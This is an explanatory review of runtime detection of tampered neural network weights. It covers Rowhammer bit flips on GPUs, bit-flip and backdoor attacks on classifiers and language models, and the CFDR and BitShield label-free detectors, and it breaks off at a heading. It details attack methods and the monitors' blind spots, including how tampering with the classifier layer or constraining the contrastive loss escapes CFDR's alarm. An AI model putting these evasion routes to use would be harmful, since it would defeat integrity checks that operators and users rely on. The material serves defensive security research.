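# Detecting tampered neural network weights at runtime without labels

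## How stored weights are changed and what can be checked without labels

A neural network is a calculation that depends on a large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs are right. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model, after which the host machine should only read them. Inference means running the frozen model on new data. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Servers usually process several inputs together as a batch.

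During training and testing, each input comes with a label, the correct answer ("this photograph shows a dog"), and accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's answer matches the label. A deployed model receives inputs without labels, so the operator cannot compute its accuracy on today's traffic. People usually run a model because they don't yet know the right answer, and where the answer does become available later, as with a biopsy result, it may take weeks. The model's confidence is not a reliable substitute for measured accuracy. A classifier typically converts its scores into numbers that add up to one, whatever the weights hold, and a damaged model can put 99% on a wrong class. The operator could occasionally rerun a small labeled test set, but this takes computing time away from real requests and covers only the inputs in the set.

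Weight tampering is any unauthorized change to the stored parameters of a deployed model. A fault injection attack changes a running model's parameters through memory or hardware to corrupt its outputs. A bit-flip attack is a fault injection attack that inverts a small number of chosen bits. A label-free check tests the model without needing the correct answers for the test data.

### Routes to a changed weight

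Most weights sit in DRAM, the main memory of a computer or graphics card (GPU), which stores each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can drain charge from neighboring rows until bits there flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, is a security problem because it lets a program change data it has no permission to access. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defense.

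That advice is now much weaker. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues reported in *GPUThor* between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off. These included 387 pairs that ECC would detect but could not correct, and two triples that it would miss. With ECC on, they crashed an A6000 and took control of the host machine. Silent corruption was thus rare compared with corruption that halts the card, and these demonstrations did not target a model's accuracy. Still, a triple flip in a weight leaves a wrong value and no error message. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* adds that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August and saw no flips under the same access patterns on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory.

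A person or program that can write to the model file, or to the memory of the process that runs it, can change any number of weights to any values without using memory disturbance. Memory disturbance can also lead to write access. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor takeover gives an ordinary program read and write access to any memory on the machine. Physical fault injection, such as disturbing a chip's supply voltage or aiming a laser pulse at it, requires access to the device and so mostly concerns hardware in the field.

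Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, list aging hardware and cosmic radiation alongside deliberate attacks as causes of flipped bits in language models, and note that saved copies of a model can also be corrupt. A monitor does not need to distinguish accidental flips from deliberate ones. An accident can hit any bit, while an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

### How few bits it takes

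The harm from one flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. A 16-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^16, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the same weight by less than a tenth of a percent. Many deployed models store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, which limits the damage, but flipping the top bit still turns 3 into −125 in a layer where most values are near zero.

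The GPUHammer tests show both ends of this range on real memory. Lin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of a single weight in each of five well-known image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. That was the worst result of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough for an average relative accuracy loss above 99%. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point in every case.

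Bit flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random ones. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) measured a fall in accuracy from about 70% to 0.18% for the classifier ResNet-18 after ten chosen flips, and cited earlier work in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percent. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, three chosen flips took one of these models from 88% task success to zero in 50 trials, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Models that build up a movement over many small steps needed roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips. Gao and colleagues changed the bits in software, so their counts measure how fragile the models are, not how easily someone could reach those bits in a real machine.

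Random faults can still be harmful. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each stored bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ended in severe failure. In representative cases, the researchers traced the failure to single bits that could reproduce it alone when flipped.

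Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) report the best recent figures for larger language models in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They took bits that existing attack methods had selected and flipped them one at a time, again in software. Their main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 8.4 before any flip. Of the 64 bits that the AttentionBreaker method selected, 61 raised it above 1,000 when flipped. On multiple-choice questions, 63 of the 64 flips reduced the model's accuracy by between 10% and 50% of its original value. Guessing among four options would lower it by about 47%, so losses near the top of that range leave the model doing about as well as chance.

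Flipping 64 bits chosen by the same method did no comparable harm to Gemma-2-2B, but flipping just three bits chosen by a different method drove that model's perplexity past 1,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that unusually large internal activations explain part of the difference, but have not tested this. A single bit flip therefore does severe damage only at particular bits in particular models, and a monitor that catches the flips one search method finds may miss others.

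### Three kinds of damage

Most of the results so far show general collapse, where the model gets worse on nearly everything. A classifier at 0.1% accuracy still returns a well-formed class name for every photograph, so only someone who knows the right answers can tell that the names are wrong. A collapsed language model is usually easier to notice, because many damaging flips make it return the same string, such as a line break, for a wide range of inputs.

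A narrower attack causes wrong answers to a few chosen inputs and leaves behavior on other inputs unchanged. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) did the equivalent to language models, targeting the questions of who was the first president of the United States and which mountain is the highest in the world. Between 3 and 14 bit flips made three models give planted false answers to both. One flip was enough to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president.

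The attack may damage the rest of the model more than its stated aim suggests. After the attack, Qwen3-8B, stored in 8-bit integers, scored 81% on a set of school mathematics problems but 48% on trivia questions. A rival attack with 50 flips left it at 68% on the same trivia set, so the first attack probably removed at least 20 points of trivia accuracy as a side effect. The damage is much less severe than that from a one-flip attack in the same comparison, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B to zero on all three test sets, but a monitor might still detect it.

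The hardest case is a backdoor, or trojan, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose (the trigger), and then returns the attacker's answer. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that reads speed-limit signs as stop signs when they carry the trigger, and reports that a single flipped bit can install such a backdoor in a full-precision model. For models with low-precision weights, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports that the trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with an average loss of 0.0% in accuracy on normal inputs.

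That last figure is a problem for any monitor that watches ordinary inputs. If accuracy on normal data stays the same, a label-free substitute for accuracy is unlikely to change either, unless the changed bit disturbs something inside the model that the final answer does not reflect.

### Checking the weights or checking the behavior

One way to detect tampering is to check the stored weights with a checksum, a short number computed from weights or code and compared with one recorded when they were known to be intact. RADAR, by Li and colleagues, divides a layer's weights into groups, derives a two-bit signature from the sum of each group, and compares it during inference with a copy in protected on-chip memory. On ResNet-18, it caught an average of 9.6 out of 10 deliberately chosen bit flips. It missed some because two bits hold little information and certain pairs of changes cancel out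 in a sum. Longer checksums miss fewer changes but add more overhead (see "What the checks cost beside normal inference").

A checksum needs no input data and works the same way for every kind of damage, since a bit flip that installs a backdoor changes the stored numbers just as one that wrecks the model does. It does not measure harm, because a flip in the lowest fraction bit produces a mismatch just as a flip in the top exponent bit does. It also depends on a trustworthy record. Karamat and colleagues argue that many deployments, such as small devices or models updated in place, have no clean copy to compare with, and that even where one exists, moving billions of weights across storage and networks for a full comparison is often impractical.

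A model can be compromised even when its weights are intact. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) damaged inference by flipping one bit in the code that runs the model, without changing the weights. They report that their attack evaded all known defenses, generally because those defenses work at the level of the model and not of the code beneath it. A checksum over the weights would still match, so it would have to cover the code as well to close this gap.

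A monitor can also check the model's behavior. It feeds data through the model, computes a quantity that needs no labels, and compares the result with the clean model's. One simple quantity, from Wang and colleagues, is the share of inputs that receive the most common answer. For one selection method, at least 14 of 64 flips in Llama-2-7B pushed this share above one half although accuracy had fallen by less than a tenth. None of the 64 flips from a harmless selection did so. The share therefore gave a sign of tampering in some cases where accuracy had changed little.

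A behavior check can in principle react to faulty code as well as faulty weights, because it examines the output. Unlike a checksum, it depends on the data passing through, so it can only detect damage that affects those data, and it may react when the data have changed but the weights have not.

### The terms of a label-free alarm

The behavior checks that concern us most use a self-supervised loss, a loss being a number that measures how far a model's output is from a target. What makes it self-supervised is that the target comes from the input itself. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A language model sees the first five words and assigns a probability to the sixth, and the text already contains the answer. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. Over a text of N tokens the average loss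 is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Llama-2-7B's clean perplexity of 8.4 thus corresponds to a loss of about 2.1, and a perplexity of 1,000 to a loss of 6.9. For images, where there is no next word, a contrastive loss can play this part; it is low when two altered views of one image get similar representations and views of different images do not.

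The reference value is the value, or range of values, of the monitored quantity recorded on the clean model. The threshold is the deviation from the reference value at which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a language model's loss on ordinary batches averages 2.1 before deployment. The operator records 2.1 as the reference value and sets a threshold of 0.5. A batch with a loss of 2.4 passes, and a batch with a loss of 6.9 raises an alarm. A batch of legal contracts in a language the model handles badly might also raise an alarm. That would be input shift, a change in the incoming data while the weights stay the same.

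Two rates describe how well such an alarm works. The false alarm rate is the share of checks on an untampered model that raise an alarm. If 4 of 1,000 batches on the clean model exceed the threshold, the rate is 0.4%. Even at that rate, a monitor that checks once a minute would raise about six false alarms a day. The detection rate is the share of checks on a tampered model that raise an alarm, so 190 alarms in 200 checks is a rate of 95%. This rate depends on the type of tampering. The monitor in this example could have a 95% detection rate for flips that cause general collapse, but only 0.4% for a backdoor that doesn't change how the model handles ordinary text, which is the same as its false alarm rate.

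## Contrastive loss as an alarm: the CFDR method and its CIFAR-10 tests

CFDR (contrastive learning-based fault injection attack detection and recovery) uses a contrastive loss as an alarm for tampering with an image classifier. It alters each incoming photograph in two ways and measures how closely the model's internal descriptions of the two versions agree. After an alarm, it tries to repair the model by retraining it on a few hundred images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe the method in a short paper, *Detection and Recovery Against Deep Neural Network Fault Injection Attacks* (2024), and call it the first defense against fault injection attacks to use contrastive learning. They presented it in 2021 at a workshop of the data-mining conference KDD, according to the National Science Foundation's record of the paper.

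### Training the classifier and keeping the projection head

CFDR needs a classifier trained with SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph in an unlabeled batch. It makes each view by cropping a random part of the photograph, enlarging it to the original size, distorting the colors and adding some blur. One view of a cat might show its ear in a greenish tint and the other its whole body in gray.

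The encoder turns each view into a vector of features, and a small network on top of it, called the projection head, turns those features into a shorter vector. In Chen and colleagues' standard setup, the encoder produces 2,048 numbers per view and the head reduces them to 128. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together so that the vectors for two views of the same photograph point in nearly the same direction, while those for views of different photographs don't.

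Training has to use several kinds of alteration. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colors, so a network that sees only crops can match them by color and learn little about shapes. Chen and colleagues found that networks trained with a single kind of alteration could match views almost perfectly and still learn features that were poor for classification. A low contrastive loss therefore does not guarantee an accurate classifier, even if the weights are intact.

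In the second phase of training, the developer freezes the encoder and uses labels to train an added classifier layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. The network in the CFDR tests has 512 features and ten classes, so this layer has 512 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 5,130 parameters. Developers who use SimCLR normally discard the projection head at this point, but CFDR keeps it because the monitor needs it to compute the loss.

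Training this way can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a SimCLR ResNet-50 of ordinary size reached 64.5% after 100 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 75.4% for one trained with labels and the same alterations. The gap was smaller in larger models, and Chen and colleagues' best SimCLR model reached 76.5%, matching a conventionally trained ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues report a typical accuracy of about 87% for their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) list 92.1% on the same data for a conventionally trained ResNet-20, a far smaller network despite its higher number. An operator who switches to SimCLR to get the alarm may therefore lose several points of accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the weights. Nobody has reported whether the alarm also works if one trains only a new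 projection head on top of an existing classifier.

### The loss on a batch of 64

For a batch of N images, the CFDR loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z_n,\hat z_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq n}\left[\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z_n,\hat z_k)/\tau)+\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_n,\tilde z_k)/\tau)\right]}$$

Here $\tilde z_n$ and $\hat z_n$ are the projection head's vectors for the two views of image n, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The temperature τ is a positive constant that sets how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. The numerator contains the similarity of the matching pair, and the denominator adds up similarities between this image's views and views of all the other images. The loss falls as matching views become more alike and rises as views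 of different images become more alike.

With 64 images, each image is compared with 63 others, and each of these contributes two terms, so the denominator has 126 terms. Suppose τ is 0.5 and views of different images have a similarity of 0. Every term in the denominator is then exp(0) = 1, and the loss for one pair is ln 126 − s/0.5, where s is the similarity between the two matching views. If s is 0.9, the loss is 4.84 − 1.80 = 3.04. The table shows this case and three others. All the values are invented for illustration.

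| Case | Similarity of matching views | Similarity of other views | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact encoder, varied photographs | 0.9 | 0 | 3.04 |
| Damaged encoder, varied photographs | 0.6 | 0 | 3.64 |
| Encoder that cannot tell photographs apart | equal to the next column | equal to the previous column | 4.84 |
| Intact encoder, 64 photographs of similar things | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.04 |

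In the last case the weights are intact, yet the loss is higher than for the damaged encoder in the second row. This could happen if the batch contained only frogs, whose views resemble one another even across different photographs. A contrastive loss depends on the mix of images in the batch as well as on the model, so it is more sensitive to input shift than a loss computed separately for each image.

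In SimCLR, Chen and colleagues average over all views, whereas this formula sums and leaves the matching pair out of the denominator. Including that pair would make little difference because the denominator already has 126 other terms, and the first two cases would give 3.08 and 3.66. Summing does change the scale, since the total over 64 pairs is about 194 in the first case and 233 in the second. Either version can serve as an alarm if the operator uses the same one for the reference value and the live batches.

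The batch size has to stay the same too. A half-full batch, with 32 images, has 62 terms in the denominator instead of 126, which lowers the loss per pair by 0.71 with no change in the model. That would be enough to hide the damage in the second row. The formula gives no result for a single image because there are no others to compare it with, so a system that classifies one photograph at a time would have to save up images before running the check.

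Wang and colleagues do not report the temperature, although it affects the size of any alarm signal. At τ = 0.1, the fall in matching similarity from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise the loss by 3.0 instead of 0.6. Ordinary differences between batches would also grow, so a lower temperature does not necessarily make a better alarm.

### From a loss to an alarm

CFDR's reference value is the clean model's average contrastive loss, $l_c$. With $l_d$ as the loss on a batch of incoming images, the monitor raises an alarm if

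$$l_d - l_c > \delta$$

where δ is the threshold, which Wang and colleagues call the fault tolerance parameter. They advise setting δ so as to limit both false alarms and missed attacks, but do not give a value or a way of finding one (see "Thresholds, false alarms and changed inputs"). They also suggest computing the loss over several batches for a more reliable decision.

In the running system, the classifier layer and the projection head both take their input from the encoder. The classifier layer produces the answer for the user, and the head produces the vectors for the loss. Wang and colleagues describe the check as running alongside inference without disturbing it. But the loss needs two altered views of every photograph, and the user normally wants an answer about the unaltered one, so the encoder has to do extra passes (see "What the checks cost beside normal inference").

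The reference value, the threshold and the program that compares them also need protection. An attacker who can write to any part of memory could raise δ and silence the alarm. RADAR keeps its signatures in protected on-chip memory for this reason, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss where CFDR should keep its reference. A fault in the projection head might also cause a false alarm, because it would change the loss but not the model's answers, which never pass through the head.

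### Why damage to the encoder raises the loss

SimCLR training arranges the encoder's weights so that this loss is low. Each layer's weights suit the output of the layer before it. An attacker who changes weights for another purpose, such as lowering accuracy, has no reason to preserve this arrangement.

One likely result is collapse. If a weight becomes very large, the feature that depends on it may dominate the vector of every image. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so all 128 views of a batch of 64 images then look alike. Matching and non-matching pairs get the same similarity, and the loss rises to about 4.84 in the example above. Damage can also make the features erratic, so that a small difference in cropping or tint changes the vector a lot. Matching views then become less similar, as in the second row of the table, which also raises the loss.

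Rakin and colleagues suggest that a small change can have such a large effect because an error in an early layer grows as later layers multiply it. When they attacked VGG16, an older type of image classifier, 9 of the 15 flips needed to reduce accuracy to 10% were in the first six layers. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, the flips tended to be spread more evenly.

The reasoning applies best to damage that affects how the encoder handles many photographs. The loss measures whether the encoder treats two views of a photograph consistently and keeps different photographs apart. It contains no information about a photograph's class. An attack that moved a few chosen photographs across a class boundary and left the rest in place could therefore change the loss very little, which is why the choice of attacks matters so much in the tests.

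### The four attacks

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 epochs for the encoder and 100 for the classifier layer. They then attacked layers ranging from 9,408 to 1,180,672 parameters, using progressive bit search (PBS), two versions of the fault sneaking attack (FSA) and the gradient descent attack (GDA).

Rakin and colleagues designed PBS to find the few bit flips that do the most damage. In each layer, it calculates how steeply the model's error changes with each stored bit. It flips the most sensitive bit, records the new error and flips the bit back. After testing every layer, it keeps the most harmful flip and starts again. The attacker needs a sample of images but no labels, because the clean model's answers serve as the correct ones. Rakin and colleagues mostly needed fewer than 20 flips to push the accuracy of conventional ResNets on CIFAR-10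 below 11%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. In the CFDR tests, PBS reduced accuracy to between 10.0% and 13.3%, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many bits it flipped.

FSA is designed to be more selective. In *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who picks R images and tries to make the model misclassify the first S in a chosen way without changing its answers on the rest. The attack searches for the smallest change to the weights that achieves this. The ℓ0 version minimizes the number of changed weights, and the ℓ2 version minimizes the overall size of the change.

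The attack hides better when more images have to keep their original answers. Zhao and colleagues, who call this number of images R, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 79.5% accuracy when clean. When R was 1,000, the attacked model's accuracy ranged from 76.4% when the attacker wanted 16 wrong answers to 78.5% when the attacker wanted one. When R was 50, accuracy fell to between 18% and 58%.

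Wang and colleagues used S = 5 and R = 20, so the attack had to preserve the answers on only 15 images. It changed almost every weight in the chosen layer and left accuracies between 10% and 17%. Anyone with a handful of labeled images could notice accuracy that low. The CFDR tests therefore cover FSA as a destructive attack but omit the setting in which its designers had shown it to be hard to notice.

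GDA, which Liu and others proposed in 2017, changes weights step by step in the direction that raises the score of a chosen class, with a penalty on the size of the change. Wang and colleagues left out the attack's final stage, which trims the list of changed weights, because it was slow. Accuracy after this attack ranged from 25% to 85%, the widest range among the attacks.

### What the detection tests found

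Wang and colleagues sampled the contrastive loss 1,000 times for the clean model and for each attacked model, using one batch of 64 test images per sample. They present the results as box plots and report that the attacked models' losses were well separated from the clean model's for all four attacks.

Most of those models were unusable. Wang and colleagues list the accuracy of 22 attacked models, and all 16 that PBS and FSA produced were at 17% or lower. Two of the PBS models scored exactly 10.00%, probably because they gave the same answer for every image. CIFAR-10's images are spread evenly over its ten classes, so any model that does this scores exactly 10%. An operator could have caught these two by counting how often each answer occurs, without a projection head or special training.

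Two GDA attacks, on layers with 36,992 and 147,712 parameters, left the model with 83.4% and 84.7% accuracy, against a typical 87% or so. Users would hardly notice a drop of two to four points, and a simple count of answers would hardly show it. If the contrastive loss of these two models was as clearly separated as Wang and colleagues say, then it can respond to damage that has barely affected the answers. This is the best evidence for the method in the paper. However, GDA could make small changes throughout a layer, and a single flip with the same effect on accuracy might disturb the encoder less.

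The separation also can't be converted into a detection rate or a false alarm rate without a value for δ. The boxes show where most of the losses fall, but false alarms come from the most unusual clean batches. A thousand batches of 64 contain 64,000 images, but the test set has only 10,000, so each image appears about six times on average. The 1,000 losses therefore show how much the loss varies within one fixed set of images, which is probably less than it would vary over months of real traffic.

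Wang and colleagues call the detection real-time but give no timings. They used one network and one dataset, and did not compare CFDR with any other detector. They did not measure an intact model's loss on changed inputs, such as foggy or noisy photographs. This matters because *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reports that SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 could fall by half under fog or frost that barely affected a conventionally trained model.

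### Repair with 512 images

The second half of CFDR repairs the model after an alarm. Wang and colleagues assumed that only 512 images were available for this repair. CFDR repeats both training phases on these images if they have labels. Without labels, it repeats only the contrastive phase, which retrains the encoder and leaves the classifier layer unchanged. Retraining stops when the loss returns to the clean reference value, when it no longer falls, or after a set number of epochs, such as 30.

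Retraining makes only 240 updates to the weights (30 epochs over 512 images, in batches of 64), compared with roughly 780,000 in the original contrastive training, if that used all 50,000 training images. So a repair can work only if the undamaged layers still hold most of what the model learned.

In many cases, enough of the network was left intact for retraining to repair it. One PBS attack had reduced accuracy to 10.0%, and six epochs of training without labels raised it to 88.7%. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for two of the attacks, by attacked layer. All the repairs in the table used unlabeled images.

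| Parameters in attacked layer | FSA (ℓ0): after attack | FSA (ℓ0): after repair | GDA: after attack | GDA: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,408 | 12.6% | 85.2% | 46.8% | 82.8% |
| 36,992 | 10.1% | 88.1% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| 147,712 | 10.5% | 87.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| 295,424 | 14.4% | 79.6% | 55.9% | 80.4% |
| 590,336 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 58.7% | 79.4% |
| 1,180,672 | 11.9% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 32.8% |

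The largest of these layers holds about a tenth of the network's weights. After attacks on this layer, the repaired models reached only 28% to 33% without labels and 35% to 45% with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that recovery becomes difficult when too many parameters have changed. They wrongly give the number as more than 1 billion in their text, but their results show 1.18 million.

Layer size only partly explains how well retraining restores accuracy. Retraining brought the model back to 80.3% after a PBS attack on a layer of 589,824 parameters, but only to 65.8% after FSA (ℓ0) on a layer of almost the same size. PBS flips a small number of bits, whereas FSA rewrote nearly the whole layer, so there was much more to relearn. When the smallest layer was attacked, the repair fell a few points short even after 30 epochs, although the layer has only 9,408 parameters. That count matches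 the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 (64 filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colors), on which every later layer depends.

Labels made little difference in the lighter cases. Repair with and without labels usually gave results within a percentage point of each other, and unlabeled repair was slightly ahead in three cases. This may be because the classifier layer was still intact, so restoring the encoder's original features was enough. The largest gap was in the worst GDA case, where labels raised the result from 32.8% to 45.4%.

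These failures cast doubt on using the loss to confirm a repair. After FSA (ℓ2) on the largest layer, retraining without labels ended after 19 epochs with the model at 28.4% accuracy. Since it stopped before the 30-epoch limit, the loss had presumably either stopped falling or returned to its clean value, but Wang and colleagues do not say which. If it had returned to its clean value, the monitor would have classified the model as healthy at 28% accuracy.

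This could happen because retraining adjusts the encoder and the projection head together, and they may settle on features that give a low contrastive loss but no longer match those the old classifier layer was trained on. The encoder may also have overfitted the 512 images, leaving the loss on new photographs high. An operator should therefore test a repaired model on labeled images before relying on it.

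An operator with a trustworthy copy of the original weights doesn't need any of this, because reloading the copy restores the weights. Retraining is useful mainly in the deployments that Karamat and colleagues describe, where no clean copy exists.

### The classifier layer is outside the monitored path

The design has a gap that follows directly from where the loss is computed. Write f for the encoder, g for the projection head, and W and b for the weights and offsets of the classifier layer. For an image x, the model computes

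$$h = f(x), \qquad \text{class scores} = Wh + b, \qquad z = g(h)$$

The loss depends only on the vectors z, which are computed without W and b, so changing W or b cannot affect the loss. A clean model and one tampered with only in this layer would have identical losses on the same views. For such attacks, CFDR's detection rate equals its false alarm rate at any threshold.

Wang and colleagues note that retraining on unlabeled images cannot repair the network if the attack was on the last layer, since the contrastive phase does not update that layer. They do not say that detection has the same limit, and their results would not have exposed the problem, because none of the attacked layers they list has 5,130 parameters, the size of their network's classifier layer.

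The gap matters because the final layer is the most convenient place for a selective attack. Zhao and colleagues compared the last three layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits. To make the model misclassify one image, FSA had to change 14,016 weights in the first of these layers, 5,390 in the next and only 222 in the final one, which acts on the scores directly. They therefore attacked only the final layer in their remaining experiments. The stealthy CIFAR-10 attacks described above, which kept accuracy within about three points of the clean model, all changed this layer, so CFDR cannot detect them.

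The last layer is a poor target for an attacker who wants to cause general collapse by flipping only a few bits. Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 bits in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 10.1% when all 20 were in the first layer, but was still 84.6% when they were all in the last layer, where there are no later layers to amplify the error. A few flips of this kind do the most harm in the encoder, which CFDR does monitor.

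An attacker with write access to memory could also change the model's answers without changing the contrastive loss. Swapping the weights for "dog" with those for "truck" would make the model label every photograph it would have called a dog as a truck, and vice versa. Rotating the weights of all ten classes by one place would make every formerly correct answer wrong.

A checksum can detect tampering in the classifier layer with little computation, because the layer holds less than 0.05% of the network's weights. Even a full spare copy of the layer would be easy to keep. CFDR would then need to cover only the encoder.

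Within the encoder, the loss is still an indirect measure, because the projection head compresses the features and may discard some differences between them, while the classifier layer uses all 512. An attack could in principle change the features enough to alter the scores while barely changing z. FSA already searches for weight changes that keep certain answers fixed, and an attacker who knows about the monitor could add the requirement that the contrastive loss stay near $l_c$. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the monitor.

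### Later work

There appears to be no published replication of the CFDR tests, or any direct extension of the method to larger models or other data. Later studies have taken up parts of the idea. Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks*, injected random bit flips into classifiers and found that self-supervised pretraining generally made them more tolerant of faults than conventional pretraining. They used three self-supervised methods other than SimCLR and did not use the loss as an alarm. Their results also suggest a risk in deploying CFDR on small devices, because self-supervised pretraining generally led to lower accuracy once they converted the networks to low-precision weights. A training method designed for such weights made up only part of the difference.

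*Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024) also uses a contrastive loss, but to detect images that an attacker has altered to mislead an intact model. Work on tampered weights has meanwhile moved to other signals. *BARE-AI* (2026), for example, proposes built-in monitors of a model's runtime behavior that detect bit flips, locate them and start a repair, and its designers intend it to work with any type of model. The evidence for CFDR's central finding, that the contrastive losses of clean and attacked models separate clearly, therefore still comes only from tests on one ResNet-18 and one set of small photographs.

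## Gradient checks on each input: BitShield

BitShield works on an existing classifier without retraining and checks each input separately, whereas CFDR needs a specially trained encoder and a batch of photographs for every check. BitShield calculates a gradient from the model's own output and raises an alarm if the size of that gradient is outside the range recorded on training data. Chen, Yuan and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They designed it for classifiers compiled into standalone programs, where an attacker can flip bits in the instructions as well as in the weights.

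### From the model's answer back to guessing

A model that knew nothing about an image would give each of C classes the probability 1/C, or 0.1 with ten classes. BitShield compares this uniform distribution, u, with the model's actual output, p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D(u,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\,\ln\frac{1/C}{p_i}$$

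D is 0 when p is uniform and grows as p moves away from uniform. If a ten-class model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other nine classes, D is about 2.4.

BitShield then computes the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which D would change if that weight changed slightly. BitShield adds up the absolute values of these numbers to get the gradient's ℓ1 norm. It does not use the gradient to adjust the weights, as training software does.

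Chen and colleagues reason that training uses gradients to move a model from random guessing to good answers, so the gradient pointing back toward guessing should reflect how the model reached its answer. Computing this gradient for every layer would take about as much computation as running the model again. In exploratory tests, they found that the last layer's gradient was enough.

D needs no labels, but it is not a self-supervised loss. Its target is the same uniform distribution for every image, so it contains no information about the image, and a good classifier's output should usually be far from it. Unlike a contrastive loss, D is not better when it is lower or higher, and the size of its gradient is meaningful only when compared with values from the clean model.

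### Confidence times feature size

For the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. As in the previous section, let h be the vector of features that enters this layer, so that the class scores are s = Wh + b. The model turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln p_i = s_i - \ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Substituting this into D and differentiating with respect to one score gives

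$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{C}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the score $s_i$, and it does so in proportion to the feature $h_j$. The gradient for that weight is therefore $(p_i - 1/C)\,h_j$. Adding up the absolute values over all classes and features gives a product of two sums:

$$\lVert g\rVert_1 = \sum_i\sum_j \left|p_i-\tfrac{1}{C}\right|\,|h_j| = \lVert p-u\rVert_1\cdot\lVert h\rVert_1$$

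The left-hand factor measures how far the output is from guessing, which is roughly the model's confidence. The right-hand factor is the total size of the features.

In the example with ten classes, "dog" contributes |0.95 − 0.1| = 0.85 to the confidence factor. The other nine classes have a combined probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9, which contributes another 0.85, so the factor is 1.7. Its maximum is 1.8, reached when one class has a probability of 1. An equal split between two classes still gives 1.6, so the factor falls far only when the model spreads its probability over many classes.

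Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, had already derived this product to recognize images unlike those a model had learned from. Such images tend to give smaller norms. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the last-layer norm wrongly accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 71.0% for feature size alone and 73.2% for the confidence factor alone. The two factors therefore carry partly separate information. However, the norm also responds to unfamiliar inputs when the weights are intact (see "Thresholds, false alarms and changed inputs").

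### The range rule and its blind spots

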